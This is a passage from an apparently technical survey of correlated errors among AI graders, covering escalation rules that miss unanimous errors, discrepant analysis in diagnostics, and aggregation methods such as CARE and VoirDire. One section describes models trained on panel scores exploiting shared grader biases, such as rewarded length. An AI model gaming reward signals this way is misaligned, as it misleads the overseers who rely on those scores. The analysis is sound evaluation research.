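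They also showed that when a model grades others by comparing their answers with its own, it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Each grader therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognize right answers to questions it got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the trend. They used a different measure, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer and subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone.

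If this trend continues, replacing old graders with better ones will reduce the number of errors, but the whole panel will share a larger fraction of those that remain. The evaluator may still benefit, because two graders can only be wrong together on items that each gets wrong. If two graders each have an error rate of 25% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 13.0% of items. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 11.1%, while reducing the error rates to 20% instead lowers it to 9.8%.

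Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered at least as much as whether they came from different families.

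Changing the prompt adds less variety than changing the model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon had seven models check product information with three prompts each, which gave 21 sets of verdicts. The errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 sets were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

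This panel was nonetheless accurate. An expert reviewed 100 items on which all 21 verdicts agreed and overturned none of them. Unlike in Kohli's study, no single model and prompt did better than the majority vote. But the comparison favored the vote, because Scarinci and colleagues counted an item's original label as correct without review if the majority agreed with it.

Running the same grader repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran individual graders several times on difficult pairs of responses. Errors were correlated across runs at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five runs are worth 1.04 independent votes. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than independent graders would have.

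### Eight models as peer reviewers

Most of these studies used tasks with a fixed set of answers. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) tested current models on a more open-ended task, reviewing scientific papers. It compared reviews by up to eight models with the original human reviews of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi.

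Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But all eight together predicted human scores only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human errors. Even their combined reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

The 2.4 to 3.0 figure resembles Kohli's effective number, but the unit is different. Wei and colleagues compare the panel with groups of real reviewers, who share some errors, while Kohli compares it with hypothetical graders who share none.

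Discussion didn't correct the shared errors. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. In another part of the study, nine models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

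Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, telling the models which weaknesses they had missed, and discouraging them from conforming. None both made the models' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

The study measures agreement with human reviewers, who can be wrong about a paper. It also gives the models no credit for real weaknesses that only they noticed. The results look better when the errors are known in advance. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

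Part of this difference comes from how the evaluator combines the results. An error that only one system notices will still appear in a combined list of errors, but it can only shift an average score slightly. Combining lists can also add false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

### Faulty and disputed labels

Some apparent shared errors come from a wrong reference label, which makes every grader that gives the right answer seem to make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models in a test got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

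Disputed labels have a similar effect. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had AI graders judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses. One user had already voted on each pair. Han and Kim published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the main results, although they later dropped one grader. Three low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all expressed a preference on 2,351 pairs. All three disagreed with the user's vote on 15.8% of these pairs, compared with 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent.

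Han and Kim caution that this doesn't prove the graders share a bias, because a single vote may be unusual. Suppose 25% of users vote for the response that most people would like less, and each grader independently misjudges what most people would like on 15% of pairs. All three graders would then disagree with the user's vote on 15.6% of pairs, compared with 3.4% if their disagreements with the vote were independent. Unusual votes could therefore account for nearly the whole effect.

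When Han and Kim combined many votes to decide which of two chatbots people preferred, unusual votes mostly canceled out. The three graders then shared only one wrong conclusion among 23 comparisons, which suggests that much of their shared disagreement with individual votes came from unusual votes. Han and Kim also cite a finding by the team behind the chatbot comparison site Arena that when twelve models unanimously preferred one response, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement may also come from unusual votes rather than the models' mistakes.

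Wrong labels can't explain all shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities, such as how many of something exist. The models' errors on the same questions had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values had less influence. A check of the answer key found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

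Kohli's data support the same conclusion. Annotators often disagreed about the 51 items that all nine graders got wrong, and on 22 of them, fewer than half chose the "correct" label. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number of graders was still only 2.67.

### Hard items

Graders can also be wrong together because some items are harder than others. Suppose nine graders are each right 97% of the time on half the items and 38% on the other half, and err independently within each half. The difference in difficulty alone gives any two graders' errors a correlation of 0.40 over the whole set, about the same as Kohli found.

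Kohli tried to rule out item difficulty as the explanation and found that it accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent graders on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But the test measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. An item that people find easy can still be hard for every model, and the test would count the resulting errors as unexplained.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They used a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty from the AI models' own answers. With difficulty accounted for, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

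This method has the opposite problem. If all the models share a bias that makes them miss certain questions, the analysis classes those questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated. When they added models from other companies, some of which could answer the "hard" questions, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

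On the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the dependence was real. The models fell into two groups, which corresponded more closely to their developers than to the subjects they were good at. On the Helm data, they could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or so similar that the method failed to detect their dependence.

In the working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found a similar pattern across 395 models. The median agreement between two models, after subtracting what their accuracy alone would produce, was 0.498. After an adjustment for each question's difficulty, the median correlation between their remaining errors was -0.018. Ten models tested on 1,500 new questions still showed a small positive dependence of 0.068 after the adjustment. Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so the adjustment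 may also have removed some shared bias.

Kohli's test therefore probably understates how much difficulty matters, while the other two probably overstate it. Difficulty probably explains much more than 7% of the shared errors, but the existing data can't show how much of the rest comes from a common bias. Many of the shared errors favor one label, which hints at a common bias because difficulty alone would not obviously push nine models the same way. On 26 of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's graders got wrong, the panel's verdict was "contradiction" when people had chosen another label, although "contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

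A score is no easier to correct when graders make the same mistake because an item is hard. In the example with two kinds of items, if each item had two possible answers, a majority of the nine graders would be right on only 23% of the hard ones. In the four-part model of a score, an error that a hard item causes in every grader is still a shared error.

The cause of a shared mistake affects which remedy is likely to work. If the item is hard, a more capable grader can help, as can more evidence, such as a source or a test result. If the graders share a bias because they were trained similarly, the evaluator needs a reviewer without that training, which for now usually means a person. If the reference label is wrong, the evaluator should correct it and keep the graders unchanged.

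## How can an escalation rule hide a shared error?

When all the graders make the same error, they don't disagree, so the three-way rule doesn't escalate it. The error is also hard to notice later because the evaluator's records show only matching scores.

### Why a shared error cancels out

In the four-part model, grader g gives item i the score

s(i,g) = q(i) + b(g) + c(i) + e(i,g).

The true quality q and the shared error c are the same for every grader. The panel's mean score for the item is therefore

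m(i) = q(i) + b̄ + c(i) + ē(i),

where b̄ is the graders' average strictness offset and ē(i) is their average grader-specific error on the item. Subtracting this mean from one grader's score gives

s(i,g) - m(i) = (b(g) - b̄) + (e(i,g) - ē(i)).

Both q and the shared error c cancel when one score is subtracted from another. The range, the variance, the standard deviation and the lone dissenter's distance depend only on differences between scores, so a change in c cannot affect them.

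For the item with scores of 8, 8 and 8, subtracting the mean leaves 0, 0 and 0, whether the output deserves a 4 or an 8.

Some statistics, such as the entropy of pass-or-fail votes, also depend on how high the scores are. But no calculation that uses only one item's scores can separate q from c, because they enter every score only as the sum q + c.

A rule that escalates items when graders disagree finds a shared error only if the graders also happen to differ about that item for some other reason. If shared and grader-specific errors are independent, a rule that escalates 20% of items will catch about 20% of the shared errors, as would a random sample of the same size.

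The proof covers only the part of an error that all the graders share. Suppose a misleading passage adds 4 points to two graders' scores and 1 point to the third's. An output that deserves a 4 then gets 8, 8 and 5, and it goes to an adversarial check because the scores have a range of 3. Disagreement is still useful partly because it can reveal errors like this one, which the graders share only in part.

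Near the end of the scale, a shared error can even reduce disagreement. Scores of 5, 7 and 8 would go to an adversarial check. If every grader scores 4 points too high, these would become 9, 11 and 12, but the scale stops at 10, so the graders give 9, 10 and 10. The range falls from 3 to 1, and the evaluator records the average without the check.

### Errors left after every dispute is settled

The counts from Kohli's nine graders show how much a very cautious rule would miss. Suppose the evaluator sends every item with a split vote to an expert who always gives the right label.

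| Panel's votes | Items | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 29 | 29 |
| Split | 681 | 251 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 29 |

The expert reviews 68% of the items and corrects 90% of the errors. The other 29 errors are all on items the expert never reviews. Reviewing 681 items at random would correct about 191 errors, so disagreement is a useful guide overall.

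Disagreement among the graders was a poor guide to the 51 items that all nine got wrong. The expert would see only 22 of these, on which the graders split between two wrong labels. Choosing the same number of items at random, 681, would have included about 35 of the 51. With pass-or-fail verdicts there is only one wrong answer, so whenever all nine graders were wrong they would agree, and the item would not reach the expert.

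Leaving the 29 errors in place may still be reasonable. Finding them would take 319 more reviews, or 11 per error, compared with 2.7 per error on the split items. At $5 per review, each correction would cost $55, which is more than the $40 that a wrong score cost in the earlier example. But the evaluator would be wrong to report that no errors remain. Every item now has either a unanimous verdict or an expert's ruling, so the records don't show that 2.9% of the results are wrong.

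### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical statisticians argued about the same problem in the 1990s. New tests for infections such as chlamydia seemed more sensitive than the established method, culture, in which a lab tries to grow the bacterium from a specimen. If the new test found an infection that culture had missed, a comparison with culture would count the new test as wrong.

Many researchers dealt with this by using discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution:

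1. Test every specimen with both the new test and culture.
2. If the results disagree, use a third test to decide which is right.
3. Assume that the results are right wherever the first two tests agree, and calculate the new test's accuracy.

*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) illustrates the method with data from 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test and culture gave different results for 10 people. The third test was PCR, which copies DNA so that even small amounts can be detected. The table shows the new test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it identifies.

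| Who counts as infected | Infected | Found by the new test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a positive culture | 23 | 20 | 87.0% |
| Discrepant analysis: PCR decides the 10 disputes | 26 | 24 | 92.3% |
| Anyone with a positive culture or PCR | 29 | 24 | 82.8% |

The last row uses PCR results for everyone with a negative culture, including the 294 people who tested negative on both of the first tests. PCR was positive for two of those 294. This row also counts one person whom discrepant analysis had reclassified as uninfected. The result depends heavily on the people for whom the first two tests agreed. If PCR had been positive for 9 of the 294, or only 3%, the new test's sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

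The estimates are too high even if a perfect third test settles the disputes, as Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually favors the new test. The size of the bias depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many specimens are abnormal. Alonzo and Pepe cite similar calculations by Miller.

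In a later article, Hadgu also objected on principle that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease. An evaluator breaks this principle by treating a panel's unanimous verdicts as correct and then using them to measure the accuracy of that panel's graders.

Discrepant analysis was partly defensible because an imperfect reference usually makes a good test look worse than it is. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity is 98% but would appear to be 67.1%. Settling disputes raises such an estimate, which can bring it closer to the truth or push it too far. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that neither the original estimate nor the revised one is always less biased.

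The defense is weaker if the third test makes the same kinds of mistakes as the new one, which Alonzo and Pepe single out as a particular concern. This may happen when an evaluator asks a stronger language model to settle disputes among other language models.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, eventually advised against the practice. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them (95.9%). A perfect third test then agrees with the new test on 8 of the 9 disputed results. Replacing the older test's results for those 9 people with the third test's raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%.

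However, both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 people on whom they agreed, including 6 infected people whom both had missed. The new test's true sensitivity is 86.3% (44 of 51 infections), but using the revised results would put it at 97.8% (45 of 46).

Settling the disputes between two tests, or two graders, shows which is right more often and by how much. In the FDA's example, the new test is right in 8 disputes and wrong in 1, so it is right for 7 more of the 220 people, a lead of 3.2 percentage points. But the disputes alone can't show whether the two tests are 96% and 93% accurate or 76% and 73% accurate.

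### Why more shared error makes graders look better

Suppose two graders give pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 items. Each is wrong on 10, including 6 that both get wrong. Each therefore makes 4 errors that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 8 items. An expert rules correctly on those 8 and sides with each grader 4 times. If the evaluator assumes that the graders are right on the other 92, each appears to have made only 4 errors and to be 96% accurate, when its true accuracy is 90%.

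If their errors were independent, they would be wrong together on only 1 item. They would disagree on 18, and each would appear to be 91% accurate. More generally, if each grader has an error rate of p and both are wrong on a share j of the items, then

apparent accuracy = 1 - p + j

and

share of items sent to the expert = 2(p - j).

The table applies these formulas to graders who are each wrong on 10 of 100 items.

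| Items both graders get wrong | Items sent to the expert | Apparent accuracy of each grader | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 18 | 91% | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 93% | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 96% | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 99% | 9 |
| 10 (identical errors) | 0 | 100% | 10 |

As the graders share more of their errors, the evaluator pays for fewer reviews and the graders appear more accurate, but more errors remain in the results. An evaluator who compared panels by apparent accuracy or review cost would choose the panel in the last row.

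The expert's skill has no effect on the apparent accuracy in this example. If the evaluator settled each of the 8 disputes by tossing a coin, each grader would still be judged right in about 4 of them and appear to be 96% accurate. The FDA notes that a coin toss would also raise the apparent agreement in its own example. The procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but can't do the reverse, so it never lowers the apparent agreement.

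The expert's rulings still improve the scores themselves. With 6 shared errors, deciding the 8 disputed items by coin toss would leave about 4 of them wrong, while a perfect expert would leave none wrong.

### Weights that reward conformity

The problem gets worse if the evaluator uses agreement to decide which graders to trust. Suppose grader A is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the others. Graders B and C are each wrong on 20% of items, and they are wrong together on 15% of items.

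B and C agree on 90% of pass-or-fail items, while A agrees with each of them on only 74%. Weights based on agreement would therefore give A the least influence, although A makes half as many errors as either of the others. A disagrees with both B and C on 21% of items and is right on 64% of those, but under these weights B and C would outvote A every time.

An evaluator might also drop A for disagreeing too often. This would have the following effect:

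| Panel | Items with a split vote | Unanimous but wrong | Error rate of unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 31% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| B and C only | 10% | 15% | 16.7% |

Dropping the best grader would cut escalations by two-thirds but increase unreviewed errors tenfold. Without human labels, the evaluator would see only the drop in escalations.

### Thresholds that cut review costs

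Errors on agreed items usually don't produce a bill the way reviews do. In the earlier calibration example, accepting the items with a range of 2 saved $500 in reviews but added $520 in error costs. A manager who tracks only the review budget would see the saving and might raise the threshold again.

The evaluator can also reduce disagreement by rewriting the rubric, choosing graders that agree more often or letting them read one another's reasons. These changes improve the scores if they remove errors specific to individual graders, but may make them worse if they lead the graders to make the same mistakes. Fewer items are escalated in both cases, so the number of escalations can't show which has happened.

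Reusing the experts' rulings as a calibration set makes a shared error harder to correct. The experts rule only on contested items, so the evaluator could collect thousands of rulings without learning how often the graders are wrong when they agree.

### Models trained on a panel's scores

Developers also use graders' scores to choose among outputs or to train models. Both uses favor outputs that the panel overrates.

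Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest average score from three graders. Across the answers, true quality has a variance of 2 and the shared error has a variance of 1. Each grader's own errors have a variance of 3, which averaging reduces to 1. If all of these are independent and normally distributed, the winner scores on average 3.5 points higher than a typical answer. The table shows where this lead comes from.

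| Part of the winner's lead | Three graders | A very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.77 | 2.04 |
| Shared error | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Grader-specific error | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Total | 3.53 | 3.06 |

With three graders, the top-scoring answer is better than a typical answer, but by only half the difference in their scores. A very large panel averages out the errors specific to each grader and selects slightly better answers. It also selects answers with slightly more shared error, because that error makes up a larger share of the differences in average score.

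In this model, the spread of an answer's scores is unrelated to their average, so a rule based on disagreement is no more likely to send an expert the answers the developer chose than the ones the developer rejected.

Training can make a shared error worse because the model learns to produce more of whatever earned a high score. If all the graders overrate long answers, the model learns to write longer ones. Its scores rise, but the escalation rule doesn't trigger a review because the graders still agree.

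*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests two ways to combine scores from an ensemble, or panel, of reward models. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for variance from the average. Both discourage a model from exploiting one grader's mistake, and they nearly eliminated such exploitation when the task was to pick the best of many answers. But neither can remove an error that the whole ensemble makes. If every grader overrates an answer by the same amount, the lowest score is too high by that amount and the variance doesn't change.

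Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models' mistakes but didn't eliminate it, because some mistakes were common to every member. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in their final training. This suggests that some shared errors come from pretraining, before a model learns to grade.

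### Cherry-pick Override

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) examined how often a panel's wrong verdicts were unanimous. The graders judged whether written evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. When the evidence conflicted, choosing "supports" or "refutes" was an error, which Xu calls a cherry-pick override.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

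The panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini decided by majority vote. It wrongly took a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. On 14 of the 28, all three graders chose the same side. On another 13, two graders outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. The remaining claim had no readable vote from one grader.

If the evaluator had escalated every split vote, a reviewer would have seen 13 of the 27 errors but not the other 14, on which the graders all agreed. A plain majority vote would have let all 27 stand, even though one grader had raised a valid objection to 13 of them.

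These counts depend on the dataset's own labels. Xu planned an independent human check but didn't complete it, so some of the verdicts counted as errors may be defensible.

Xu also tried recording "conflicting" whenever any grader chose it. This reduced errors from 28 to 15, but accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%. Confidence was not much help either, averaging 0.90 when the panel wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it was right to do so.

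Some of the shared error came from the instructions. When the graders had no "conflicting" option, the panel took a side on 88.7% of the claims with conflicting evidence. Adding the option reduced this to 18.7%. In a separate test, four newer models each worked alone. They took a side 21 to 48% of the time with detailed instructions about conflicting evidence, and 59 to 64% of the time with a prompt that only named the four options. An evaluator who leaves an option out of a rubric, or describes it too briefly, can cause the same error in every grader.

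Xu then asked the newer models whether the same evidence contained both substantial support for the claim and substantial evidence against it. The models had to quote a passage for each side and couldn't see their earlier verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly taken a side, Terra reported a conflict only 7.5% of the time and Sonnet only 11.6%. The other two models often missed conflicts that they had reported in their own verdicts, so Xu drew no conclusion about those models.

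## Can a statistical model remove a shared error without human labels?

An evaluator can't separate quality from a shared error using one item's scores, but usually has scores for thousands of items. If some graders share a bias more strongly than others, the correlations between graders may reveal it. Suppose four graders score long answers much too high and two score them only slightly too high. The four graders' scores will correlate more strongly with one another than with the other two graders' scores, and a statistical model could use this pattern to estimate the bias and subtract it.

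Several methods from 2026 can remove part of a shared error without human labels, but they require an assumption about quality that can't be verified from the scores.

### What unlabeled scores can show

To let a bias affect graders unequally, the four-part model needs two more numbers for each grader:

s(i,g) = a(g) × q(i) + v(g) × c(i) + b(g) + e(i,g).

Here a(g) is how strongly grader g responds to quality and v(g) is how strongly it responds to the source of the shared error. In the original model, both are 1 for every grader.

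In that case no amount of unlabeled data can help, because quality (q) and the shared error (c) affect the scores only through their sum. For example, quality could have a variance of 2 with no shared error, or quality and the shared error could each have a variance of 1. If everything is normally distributed and independent, the sum has the same distribution in both cases, so the scores do too. More items give a better estimate of that distribution but never show which case is true. A perfect estimate of the sum would have a correlation of 1 with quality in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

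If the graders respond unequally, the scores contain more information. Suppose six graders score answers that vary independently in quality and length. The table shows how many points a one-standard-deviation rise in quality or length adds to each grader's score.

| Graders | Effect of quality | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| D, E and F | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Fitting a model to enough items could reveal that two hidden factors affect these scores, but not which one is quality, because swapping the two columns would not change the distribution of scores. The covariance between A and D, for example, is 0.8 × 0.2 + 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.4 either way.

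Shin and Sala (2026) prove a stronger version of this limit in *VoirDire*. If two normally distributed factors are equally strong, the model can't even find the two separately, because any rotated pair, such as "quality plus length" and "quality minus length", would fit the scores just as well.

### How CARE works

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, deal with the problem by adding assumptions. Their method for numeric scores has five steps:

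1. **Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the graders' scores.** For normally distributed scores, an entry of 0 means that two graders are unrelated once the other graders' scores are taken into account.
2. **Split this matrix into S - L.** S is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are 0, and it holds direct links between particular graders, such as two versions of one model. L is low-rank, meaning that a few hidden factors can account for all of it.
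3. **Extract the factors from L.** Each factor is an eigenvector of L, a list of numbers that shows how strongly each grader follows it.
4. **Choose the strongest factor as quality.**
5. **Weight the graders by how strongly they follow that factor.**

For the split, a computer minimizes

½‖Θ - (S - L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖\*),

where Θ is the inverse covariance matrix. The first term penalizes a poor fit. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of S, so it favors few direct links, and ‖L‖\* is the sum of the singular values of L, so it favors few factors. The settings γ and τ control how much these penalties matter.

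Step 3 avoids the rotation problem by assuming that the factors differ in strength and that the graders' responses to them are orthogonal, meaning that for any two factors, the products of each grader's two responses add up to 0. Small departures from this assumption cause small errors.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles verdicts and preferences. It sorts the graders into three groups with no direct links between them, then averages the products of three scores, one from each group. These averages can identify the hidden types of item, such as "good and long" or "bad and long", without the rotation problem. The method still has to determine which types are good.

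In one test, Zhao and colleagues added a recognizable bias by combining ten language models and two human annotators with two simple programs that reacted to length or keywords. The length program had a loading (its strength of association) of 0.74 on the second factor and 0.10 on the first. Both people had loadings of 0.34 on the first factor and less than 0.08 on the second. CARE can therefore isolate a bias concentrated in a few graders, which is easier than isolating one that affects them all.

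### Results on 12 benchmarks

The main tests used 11 to 20 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. On the six benchmarks with numeric scores, CARE had a lower average error than every competing method.

| Benchmark | Error of plain average | Error of best competing method | Error of CARE | Reduction from best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 33.66 | 29.07 | 27.63 | 5.0% |
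| FeedbackQA (answers) | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 7.9% |
| Review-5K (scientific papers) | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 13.9% |
| Summarize from Feedback (summaries) | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 2.7% |
| UltraFeedback (chatbot responses) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 8.4% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 24.8% |

CARE's headline result is an error 26.8% lower than majority vote's on UltraFeedback. Plain averaging also did much better than majority vote there, and CARE's error was only 9.2% lower than averaging's.

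Zhao and colleagues also report typical reductions in error of 17.4% compared with averaging and 12.8% compared with majority vote. These figures sum the errors across all six benchmarks, but ASSET uses a scale of 0 to 100 and the others use much shorter scales, so ASSET accounts for 84% of the total error of plain averaging. If each benchmark counts equally, the reductions are 15.2% and 17.6% respectively, and the reduction compared with the best competitor on each benchmark is 10.5%.

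CARE-Tensor beat the best competitor on five of the six benchmarks with verdicts or preferences, by 1.0 to 9.6 percentage points, and lost by 0.4 points on the other. The version for numeric scores was less reliable on these tasks. On one set of preferences, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for plain averaging.

These tests used some human labels. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset, or 750 labeled items in a dataset of 5,000, to choose settings such as γ. An evaluator with that many labels could also use them to set the graders' weights directly, but none of the competing methods did.

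Shin and Sala, who worked on CARE, later tested it on a partly different set of 12 benchmarks. The better of its two versions beat all the simpler methods on nine of them. It did worse than plain averaging on two of the others, and worse than majority vote on the third.

### When the strongest factor is a bias

CARE assumes that graders agree mainly because they recognize quality. Zhao and colleagues checked this by treating each factor in turn as the measure of quality. On all four benchmarks where CARE found more than one factor, the strongest factor gave the lowest error. On UltraFeedback, for example, the error was 0.62 with the strongest factor and 0.78 with the next best. The check needed human scores, so an evaluator who has none can't repeat it.

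In the example with six graders, the assumption is false because length affects every grader more than quality does. Suppose each grader also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The graders' responses to quality and length overlap, so CARE's factors are mixtures of the two:

| Weights | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest factor: all six graders equally | 0.31 | 0.94 |
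| Second factor: A, B and C minus D, E and F | 0.80 | -0.27 |

CARE would choose the first factor, so its output would mainly measure length. The second factor is better because D, E and F respond to little except length, so subtracting their scores removes most of length's effect. But if the two columns of effects were swapped, the scores would look the same and CARE's choice would be right.

A small set of human scores can show which factor to use. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the one that best matches human ratings. If people accurately scored 30 randomly chosen answers in this example, the second factor would match their scores better about 99% of the time. The scores would also show whether higher values of the factor mean better or worse answers. With many more human scores, the evaluator could fit the weights directly and reach a correlation of 0.86 with quality.

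Zhao and colleagues' simulations include a similar failure. When most of the simulated scores depended on a bias rather than quality, the accuracy of CARE's version for numeric scores fell to about chance as the bias grew stronger. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but it had the correct grouping of the graders and a small labeled set that showed which hidden types were good.

An evaluator can sometimes find a shared error without human scores by comparing the model's factors with measurable features of the answers. A correlation of 0.94 between a factor and answer length would be suspicious. But longer answers may be better, and this check works only for biases that the evaluator thinks to measure.

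### Changing the answers

VoirDire gets the missing information by having a program or language model rewrite some of the answers, changing a feature such as length or formatting while trying to keep the quality the same. The same graders score both versions. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out quality and leaves the effect of the feature, plus some random error.

If the evaluator lengthened answers by one standard deviation in the six-grader example, scores from A, B and C would rise by about 1.4 points and scores from D, E and F by about 1.6. Weights of 1.6 for the first three graders and -1.4 for the others would cancel this effect. The combined score would have a correlation of 0.85 with quality, almost as high as with weights fitted to human scores.

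In Shin and Sala's tests, VoirDire beat every competing method, including CARE, on 11 of 12 benchmarks. Compared with the strongest competitor on each, it reduced error by an average of 7.4% on numeric scores and raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the other tasks. But for each benchmark, Shin and Sala used labeled items to pick 2 to 6 kinds of rewrite from 12 to 53 candidates, so these gains also depended on human labels.

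The method also relies on someone's judgment that the rewriting didn't change the quality, since padding can make a good answer worse. It can't correct an error that nobody thought to test for. If all the graders mark the same false historical claim as correct, changing the length of an essay won't reveal the mistake.

### Dependence between verdicts

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, take a different approach to pass-or-fail verdicts. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, has a term for each pair of graders. If J(g) is 1 when grader g passes an item and 0 when it fails it, the probability of a set of verdicts on an item with true label y is proportional to

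exp(Σ h(g,y) × J(g) + Σ W(g,k,y) × J(g) × J(k)),

where the second sum covers every pair of graders. The number h reflects a grader's own tendency to pass such items. A positive W means that two graders pass items together more often than their separate tendencies would predict.

If W is the same for good and bad items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between graders. If W differs, the best rule also depends on which graders agree. An algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's estimates all the model's parameters from the graders' verdicts, without human labels.

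Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the difference with three imaginary graders. Graders 1 and 3 usually agree, and both tend to pass bad items. On one item, grader 1 votes to fail and the other two vote to pass. A model that assumes independence gives the item a 96.8% chance of being good, while the correct Ising model gives it 3.8%. But this pattern of votes is very rare, and across all eight possible patterns, the Ising model is right 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the independence model.

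They also prove that a rule based on independence can keep making errors however many graders it uses, even if each grader is usually right. The following numbers satisfy the conditions of their theorem:

| Items | Share of graders that pass the item |
|---|---|
| Good items, 80% of the time | 95% |
| Good items, 20% of the time | 5% |
| Bad items | 30% |

Each grader passes 77% of good items and 30% of bad ones. A rule that assumes the graders err independently fails every item that only 5% of them pass. If half the items are good, this rule's error rate approaches 10% as the panel grows. The error rate approaches 0 under a rule that passes any item that nearly all graders pass or nearly all fail.

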